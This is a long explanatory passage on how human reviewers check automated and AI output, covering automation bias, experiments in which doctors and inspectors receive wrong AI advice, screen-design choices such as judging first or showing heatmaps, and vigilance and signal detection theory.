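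The machine's answer can also make people doubt a judgement they would otherwise have trusted. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 30 doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with and without an automated diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology and from 86% to 27% among the others. Both groups also became less confident. Presumably some doctors sensed a problem but accepted the diagnosis anyway.

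To explain these findings together, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people distribute their attention. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Practice does not eliminate complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it.

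Inattention can explain why making people look at the evidence isn't always enough, since a person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found something close to this in airline pilots on simulated flights. When the pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there. A reviewer's statement that they checked a case is therefore weak evidence that they did.

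### Doctors given wrong advice

The most cited result on AI is from breast screening. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was an AI's, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were correct, to let the radiologists get used to the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Romeo and Conti give the accuracy for each group:

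| Radiologists | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a rating that was too high, which is a commission error. Omission errors were about equally common in all three groups.

The radiologists did not rate the mammograms without advice, so the first column includes any help they got from right advice. The differences therefore combine that help with the harm done by wrong advice, though people often read them as harm alone because they are so large. The simulation may also have exaggerated the harm, because researchers who choose the errors can put them on cases that radiologists would normally get right. A real AI's mistakes tend to fall on cases that people also find hard,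 and following wrong advice doesn't lower a radiologist's accuracy on a case they would have got wrong alone.

With 30% of the advice wrong, as in the main set, inexperienced radiologists would average about 62% correct. If only 5% of the advice were wrong and they behaved the same way, they would average about 77%. But radiologists who see a wrong answer only once a month could be even more likely to accept it, because they have less reason to be suspicious. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it can't be used to predict how many errors a particular hospital will get.

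In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, saw fictitious AI advice and then diagnosed them again. When the advice was right, the share of correct diagnoses rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the type of case. When it was wrong, the share fell by 24 points, yet the doctors' confidence went up by almost six.

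Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real mistakes by commercial software in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with the AI's markings and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the AI had marked at least one thing that wasn't an aneurysm, such as a loop in a healthy vessel.

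The three least experienced radiologists rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal 63% of the time when they read without the AI, but only 23% of the time when they saw its markings. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21 out of 30 with the markings. The three moderately experienced radiologists shifted less, from 60% to 47%, a difference that could have been chance. The three most experienced didn't shift at all.

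The AI also helped the inexperienced radiologists, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few scans that drop could have been chance. Missing an aneurysm is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so these radiologists may well have been better off with the AI, despite automation bias. But the experiment did not test omission errors, because Kim and colleagues chose scans with false alarms and none on which the AI had missed an aneurysm. Several of the radiologists said they weren't very worried about such misses because they assumed the company had tuned the software to find everything.

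*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right about the size of the harm, but its existence is better supported, because experiments with pilots, students and doctors all find it.

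### Learning from results

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether reviewers learn from experience where a system goes wrong. They recruited physicians online, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease and decided whether to give them a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

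The AI's labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

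In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

The labels probably had this effect because they changed what the physicians saw. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and watched about 16 of them recover. Discovering that the drug was useless required comparing them with untreated patients, and the group had only six or seven of those. The physician treated only about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and so saw about eight recoveries after treatment, a difference that seemed to confirm the labels but came from believing them. The same could happen at a factory where reviewers scrap every flagged board, since nobody would find out how many were sound.

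The AI's labels account for only part of the mistake. People often overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, and no group of physicians did the task without labels. The effect of the labels is the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them the system was untested. A specialist treating a familiar disease would have other knowledge to rely on.

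### Wrongful overrides

Reviewers who are less accurate than a machine often do best to follow it, even though that means accepting its mistakes. If each case has two possible answers, the machine is right 95% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, then only the machine is right in 14.25% of cases and only the reviewer is right in 4.25%. They therefore disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the machine is right in about 77% of those.

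A reviewer who always accepts the machine's answer scores 95%. One who can't tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, and overrules the machine in a random half of all disagreements, scores 90%. To improve on the machine, a reviewer has to be right in more than half of the overrides, and the clinicians in the knee-scan study were not. An excellent judge of disagreements could reach 99.25%, but most people probably fall far short of that.

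This is also a problem for research that counts only wrongly accepted answers. The reviewer who always accepts the machine's answer catches no errors and looks completely biased, but scores five points higher than the reviewer who overrules it at random. An organisation that tests its reviewers should count wrongful overrides as well as caught errors, or it may reward people for making the results worse.

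Overruling correct output can be catastrophic. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

In inspection work, false alarms are the usual reason people overrule correct output. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", which they attributed largely to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the target is, so most alarms are false and people learn to ignore them.

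About 85% of the factory's flags, for example, are false, so a reviewer who dismisses a flag without looking is usually right, and doesn't find out about a mistake once the board has left the building. If the reviewer passes a random 10% of the 585 flagged boards without checking them, it saves almost an hour, but on average nine more defective boards go out, on top of the ten that the system missed. In each of those nine cases, the reviewer overrode a correct flag.

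Trust also seems to be easier to lose than to gain. Romeo and Conti note that a machine's failures, especially the first, can sharply reduce people's trust in it. In one experiment they review, people who saw a system's weaknesses early made fewer errors from overreliance but later underestimated what the system could do. An early fault could therefore affect how reviewers use a system long after its makers have fixed it.

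Kahn and colleagues tried to measure both mistakes in the same people. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

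In the easier rounds where the AI gave advice, cadets followed it in switching to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time. These are percentages of all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill, the figures were about 8% and 18%.

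Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that this was the more common mistake. These figures are probably much too high. They seem to cover nearly every easier round with AI advice, and Kahn and colleagues count anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. A cadet whose first answer was already correct had no reason to switch, and cadets had got 77% of the practice rounds right. The comparison is therefore useful evidence about wrongly accepted advice, but it doesn't show how often people overrule a machine that is right.

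### Experience, training and accountability

Experience protects reviewers from wrong machine advice less than organisations often assume. It helped in the mammogram and aneurysm studies, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with wrong advice. The aneurysm result for very experienced radiologists is based on only three people. Romeo and Conti also describe a study of 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, in which people with better diagnostic skills and specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong AI advice.

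The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had medical training but no knowledge of the fictitious disease, and they made much the same mistakes as members of the public had made in an earlier version. Skill at the particular task seems to protect people because it lets them judge the case without the machine. A job title or years of service are poor substitutes, and even skilled radiologists got little protection from omission errors.

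The evidence on training is mixed. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's recommendations, another that they must check them, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong recommendations, the three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59. Only the third group made significantly fewer of these commission errors than the others, and its training made no difference to omission errors. Working with a partner and adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation had no effect on either kind of error.

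This suggests that explaining how people go wrong works better than ordering them to check. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) also found that warnings could reduce a biased AI's influence on people's decisions in a medical task. But warnings may also make people reject right answers, a risk that studies of wrong advice can't detect.

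Longer courses don't fully protect people from accepting wrong output. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, and half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Because all 44 were trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

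The West Point results don't prove that training works either, although Kahn and colleagues suggest it as an explanation. The cadets had more education in AI, but they were also better at the task, expected to use such systems in their careers and took the test three years after the public did. In the statistical model, knowledge of AI did not predict how often people followed wrong advice. More knowledge may not always help. In an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, which Romeo and Conti summarise, people with little background in AI tended to distrust it, those with a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those with the most struck the best balance.

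There is only weak evidence that making reviewers accountable improves their checking. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful people feel responsible, and the researchers looked for this pattern after the main test had failed. In an experiment on choosing job applicants, also in Romeo and Conti's review, telling people that the AI could be wrong made them check it more thoroughly, but emphasising their responsibility did not significantly change how much they checked.

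Accountability can even encourage people to follow the machine. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was there, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said that a positive AI finding unsettles the doctors who refer patients, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Radiologists who expect more blame for dismissing a real aneurysm than for ordering an unnecessary scan will probably accept more of the AI's false alarms.

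## How and when to show the reviewer the machine's answer

Besides training reviewers and holding them accountable, an organisation can change the screen they work from. The designer has to choose when the machine's answer appears, whether it appears as a label, a score or a mark on the image, and whether an explanation comes with it.

### Before, after or on request

Many systems show their answer along with the case. This is usually fastest because the reviewer can go straight to whatever the machine found, but the machine's answer can also anchor the reviewer's. Reviewers who have to record a judgement before seeing the machine's answer assess the case independently, but they must do a full, unaided examination every time and sometimes take a second look afterwards.

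*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. Most of this difference came from less serious findings. For findings that need immediate care, the order hardly mattered (67% and 65%).

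Judging first made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 90% with it and 91% without. (The AI alone scored 94%.) On findings that radiologists seldom disagree about, those who judged first did better when the AI was wrong, 66% against 62%, and worse when it was right, 94% against 96%. If these differences are real, judging first improves accuracy on such findings only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance. But any organisation with a fairly accurate machine faces the same problem, since a small loss on the many right answers can cancel a large gain on the few wrong ones.

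The radiologists who judged first also revised only about 5% of the answers on which the AI disagreed with them, even though it was more accurate than they were. Other reviewers make more use of an answer they see after making their own judgment. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025), inexperienced doctors looked for fractures in children, then reconsidered with the AI's help. They corrected 4.1% of their diagnoses and changed another 1.5% from right to wrong.

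Having reviewers judge first adds less time than one might expect. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists took a median of 152 seconds per image when they judged first and 139 seconds when they didn't, and the averages were almost identical. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with clinicians, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the AI gave a second opinion and 631 when it gave the first, a difference that could have been due to chance. After the researchers removed six participants who had ignored the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was statistically significant.

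Another option is to hide the machine's answer behind a button. This saves time on easy cases and lets reviewers choose when to get help, but they may choose to nearly every time. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms each, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists opened the suggestion in 84% of cases. They rated 78% of breasts correctly where the suggestion was right and 28% where it was wrong, a gap about as wide as the one in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment. Having to press a button did not obviously protect the radiologists from wrong suggestions, although the experiment had no comparison group that saw the suggestions automatically.

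### Steps that make the reviewer think

Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think. Other forms include checklists and compulsory pauses. Doctors used such steps to guard against diagnostic errors before researchers tried them with AI.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of holding back an AI's suggestion with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Depending on the version, participants had to click to see its suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

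| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled correct answers on the meals the AI got wrong, but people who went through them still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the table implies that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The steps seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong.

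Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex, and tended to like and trust the designs with which they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. An organisation that chooses the display its reviewers prefer could therefore end up with one that helps them catch fewer mistakes. On the complete task of picking both ingredients, forcing helped catch the AI's mistakes mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

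The three versions did not differ significantly in effectiveness, but they do differ in how much time they take. In the factory example, a 30-second wait on each of the 585 flagged boards would add almost five hours to the ten hours of checking, unless the reviewer examined the board during the wait.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested judging first in a harder case, with an AI that got steadily worse. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes them all as physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation tests. Half saw the AI's answer before listening, and the other half gave their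 own answer first and could then revise it.

The AI was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, then on 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the later blocks. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not help. In the last block, those who judged first scored 52% and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The judge-first group's unaided answers did not get significantly worse over the experiment, so these participants had often recorded the right answer and then abandoned it. Their confidence in their own first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

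Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

Some of this is unsurprising. Suppose a participant working alone is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent of the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on about three sounds in the first block, four or five in the second, five in the third and seven or eight in the last. One person could easily overlook the change between the first two blocks. But across the 24 people who judged first, disagreements would rise from about 72 out of 240 to about 108, which a simple monitoring program could detect. The best argument for judging first may be that an organisation that stores the first answers can detect the machine's failures even when no reviewer notices them.

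The experiment has clear limits. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, and real systems rarely drop to 0% within 40 cases. Schlicker and colleagues report that experience made no difference to the results, but with 11 experienced doctors they could have detected only a large effect.

Other evidence is more favourable to having people judge before they see the machine's answer. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers 12 descriptions of classroom situations and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. They also received AI-written advice, which was wrong half the time. Compared with the others, those who judged before seeing the advice had 1.9 times the odds of a correct answer when the advice was wrong and 0.82 times the odds when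 it was right, though the second difference could have been chance. Such a high error rate favours any design that makes people more sceptical.

The results may differ because of the kind of task. A person who disagrees with the AI about a meal can check the plate again for rice, but listening again to a faint heart murmur may not settle the disagreement, and the person then relies on the machine's reputation. This is only a guess, since the experiments also differ in their participants and in how often the AI was wrong. Forcing also failed in an experiment with 373 people cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), where three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

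### A label, a score or a marked region

A label such as "defective" is quick to read but doesn't show how close the decision was. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's confidence as a percentage, plus a red triangle on any finding that scored 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 48% of findings that scored between 60% and 65%, but only 20% of those between 55% and 59%.

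Some of that 28-point jump would have happened without the triangle, because findings with higher scores are more likely to be real. Radiologists who judged first, and seldom revised their answers, showed a jump of 15 points. The triangle may therefore account for about half of the larger jump, even though the displayed percentages were nearly the same on either side of the cutoff. A separate label for borderline cases might help, but the experiment didn't test one.

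A score from a well-calibrated system shows which cases are borderline. A marked region shows the reviewer where to look, which a label or score does not, and can save them from searching the whole image for the reason behind a flag. But the reviewer may then search the rest of the image less carefully. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research on older mammography software in which radiologists were more likely to miss abnormalities that the software had also missed.

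### When an explanation helps

Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the machine's answer, so they both mark a region and give a kind of explanation. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested them on two real inspection tasks. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects, and 113 US radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw the AI's score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen half of each group also saw a heatmap.

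| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Heatmaps improved the overall performance of both factory workers and radiologists and took no extra time. But they helped only the factory workers catch the AI's mistakes. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer wrong predictions than radiologists without them. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that difference, so it may have been due to chance.

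The percentages of the AI's wrong predictions that people overruled are also based on very few images. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it made five mistakes on the 200 boards and five on the 50 X-rays. The average worker caught about 4.8 of the five with a heatmap and 4.3 without. On the other 195 boards, heatmaps prevented about ten wrongful overrides per worker. With heatmaps, the average radiologist made about four fewer wrongful overrides but caught about 0.3 fewer of the AI's mistakes. In both settings, most of the benefit came from people no longer overruling the AI when it was right. The radiologists' results could be explained entirely by heatmaps making them defer to the AI more.

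Heatmaps probably helped the workers more because their marks were easier to check. Each worker had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, so a mark on a missing part took a glance to confirm, and a mark on a speck of dust took a glance to dismiss. A radiologist who sees a coloured patch over a faint shadow still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. (The factory's AI was also more accurate than the radiologists', so this isn't a clean comparison.)

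*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Its example is an AI that reports whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can check the answer only by solving the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations instead show which features influenced the machine, which doesn't make the answer easier to check.

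Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier papers. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so without explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

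Better evidence comes from experiments that varied how hard the checking was. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people find the exit from mazes with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Drawing the AI's path made no difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest ones it made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Paths that were easier to check reduced such mistakes more, and so did paying people more for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. But every wrong path in these mazes visibly ran through a wall, and real explanations don't reliably make errors that visible.

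The maze also shows why explanations help reviewers catch false alarms much more than misses. A valid path proves that the maze has a way out, but an invalid path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, an inspector can check a mark around a supposed crack, but no mark can show that a passed board is sound.

An explanation can even show the machine's mistake without clearly helping people catch it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were 73% accurate. Predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered that by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when heatmap-style explanations came with them. That 2.2-point difference could have been chance, although the data don't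 rule out a benefit from the explanations of up to about seven points.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the AI's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations could help a clinician notice this, but to benefit, the clinician still had to realise that it made the prediction worthless and then diagnose the patient unaided.

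Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also found no significant difference in errors between radiologists who could open a heatmap and those who couldn't. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases that had one. A more detailed explanation charted how features such as density and age had supposedly affected the suggestion, but radiologists looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

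Explanations may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered, saw the AI's prediction and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy improved after they saw the prediction, while their confidence stayed about the same, and the explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy further.

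*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) argues that the problem is explaining only the machine's own decision, which most forcing designs also do. It proposes building the display around the hypotheses a person is weighing. For a suspect solder joint, the display might show the evidence for a bad joint next to the evidence for a harmless reflection. The reviewer would have more to read on every board, so this would suit a short queue of difficult cases better than 585 flags.

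### Showing uncertainty

If the machine shows when it is unsure, reviewers can in principle focus on the cases that need them. Recent experiments give this idea only limited support. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave student and qualified radiographers AI heatmaps of bone X-rays and a diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

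*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research that suggests why showing people an AI's uncertainty may not help them. In one experiment, showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases on which the AI was unsure. In another, hedged wording made people accept fewer of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and did not improve accuracy.

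A high confidence score can also make people less willing to accept the machine's answer. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people rated whether someone was lying after seeing an AI's rating. When a less accurate AI was very confident that the person was lying, people's ratings differed from the AI's by an average of 40 points, compared with 6 points when it was undecided. Part of this gap arises because anyone who stays near the middle of a scale is further from an extreme rating. But the difference was only about 23 points when the AI was equally confident that the person was truthful, so people seem to have been especially reluctant to accept an accusation.

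Explaining the AI's uncertainty may not add much either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. People's average confidence in their decisions was 5.8, 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7, respectively, and they reported relying on the AI about equally in all three groups.

Some uncertainty displays save time. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. Showing where the AI was uncertain cut the average review from 45 to 39 seconds and raised trust in the outlines from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. Hospitals should be careful with such results, because a display that merely reassured the physicians would also make them faster and more trusting.

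Confidence scores can still help, since people in the *Beyond Accuracy* experiment did better when the AI's confidence tracked its correctness. But a good score may be more useful for deciding which cases to refer to a reviewer than as a number on the screen that a busy reviewer has to interpret.

### Choices and signs of failure

If a system is fairly accurate and its flags are easy to check, a sensible starting point is to show reviewers its answer immediately, with the suspect region marked. Having reviewers judge the case before they see the answer makes more sense where errors are common or serious, or where the organisation will use those first judgments to monitor the machine. Detecting the signs in the last column requires cases with known answers or a log of what reviewers did.

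| Choice | Evidence | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's answer first | Slightly faster in *From Tool to Teammate*; more agreement with flags, right or wrong, in Fogliato and colleagues | Reviewers agree with the machine about as often on its known errors as on other cases |
| Reviewer's judgement first | Helped against wrong advice in Yan; no help with a failing AI in Schlicker and colleagues | Reviewers almost never revise, or their revisions spoil more answers than they correct |
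| Answer on request | Radiologists opened it in 84% of cases in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Reviewers open it at once on nearly every case |
| Forced wait | Among the forcing steps that reduced acceptance of wrong answers in Buçinca and colleagues, with no overall gain | Reviewers do something else during the wait |
| Label with a cutoff | Reports of findings jumped at the cutoff in Fogliato and colleagues | Reviewers treat cases just above and just below the cutoff very differently |
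| Score or uncertainty display | Little or no help when the AI was wrong in Rainey and colleagues | Reviewers get faster and more trusting but catch no more errors |
| Heatmap or marked region | More errors caught by factory workers but not by radiologists in Senoner and colleagues | Reviewers miss more defects outside the marked regions |
| Explanation of the machine's reasoning | No significant protection from a biased AI in Jabbour and colleagues | Reviewers' confidence rises and their accuracy doesn't |

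## Keeping reviewers alert when errors are rare

Even with a well-designed screen, a person who checks passed boards at the factory will find a defect only about once every sixteen hours. Military radar operators had a similar job in the Second World War, spending hours watching for faint, rare signals. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how long people can keep this up.

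### Mackworth's clock

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a single hand move around a blank clock face for two hours. The hand moved one step every second, but 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two steps at once, and the watchers had to respond. They caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74% in the second and 72% in the last, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

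Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance with a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on how well people were doing. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about why performance declines during long periods of watching. Overload theories hold that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource that only rest restores. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich et al., 2025) cites supporting experiments in which performance fell further on more demanding tasks. Underload theories hold that watching is too monotonous to keep people's attention, so they respond automatically or start thinking about something else.

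If people's attention declines because they have used up a mental resource, paying them shouldn't restore it. If their attention declines because the task is dull, pay could make the task worth attending to. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that pay does help. This doesn't settle the question, because people might hold some effort in reserve until they are paid for it. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory explains the decline, and that motivation, mind wandering and control of attention all contribute.

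### How much evidence a person demands

Signal detection theory separates two reasons an inspector may start to miss more defects. Good and bad boards may have become harder to tell apart, or the inspector may now want stronger evidence before rejecting a board.

Suppose we can express how suspicious each board looks to the inspector as a number. Good boards average 0 and defective boards average higher, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is called d′ ("d prime"). Psychologists often call it sensitivity, but "discriminability" is a safer name here because "sensitivity" can also mean the share of defective boards found. The inspector rejects every board whose number is above a cutoff, called the criterion.

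An ideal inspector, who minimises the total cost of errors, rejects a board when

how many times likelier the impression is from a defective board than from a good one > (share of good boards ÷ share of defective boards) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If the right-hand side is *k*, the cutoff is at d′/2 + ln(*k*)/d′.

This example assumes that d′ = 2 and both errors cost the same. If half the boards are defective, *k* is 1 and the cutoff is 1, halfway between the two averages. The inspector finds 84% of the defective boards and wrongly rejects 16% of the good ones. If only 1% are defective, *k* is 99 and the cutoff rises to 3.3, well above the average defective board. The inspector now finds about 10% of the defective boards, even with the same eyesight and full attention.

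That seems absurd, but it minimises the number of errors. Out of 10,000 boards with 100 defective, this inspector misses 90 and wrongly rejects five, for a total of 95 errors. Keeping the cutoff at 1 would produce 16 misses and 1,571 false alarms. The low detection rate is wrong only if a miss costs more than a false alarm, which it usually does:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cutoff | Defective boards found (of 100) | Good boards rejected (of 9,900) |
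|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 44 | 158 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 |

If a missed defect costs the factory $200 and scrapping a good board costs $20, the second row applies. An inspector who hears complaints about every scrapped board but never about missed defects may act as if the first row applied.

The machine's sorting also changes how often the inspector should expect a defect, since about 15% of flagged boards are defective, compared with 0.1% of passed boards. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and d′ = 2 for both groups, an ideal inspector would find 56% of the defects in flagged boards but fewer than 1% of those in passed boards. Asking someone to check passed boards therefore achieves little unless the factory also tells them how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

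### What changes during a watch

Researchers have used this theory since the 1960s to work out what declines during a watch. Early experiments mostly found that people became stricter about what they reported. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate describe, covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. It found that discriminability usually fell too, with an average effect size of 0.73.

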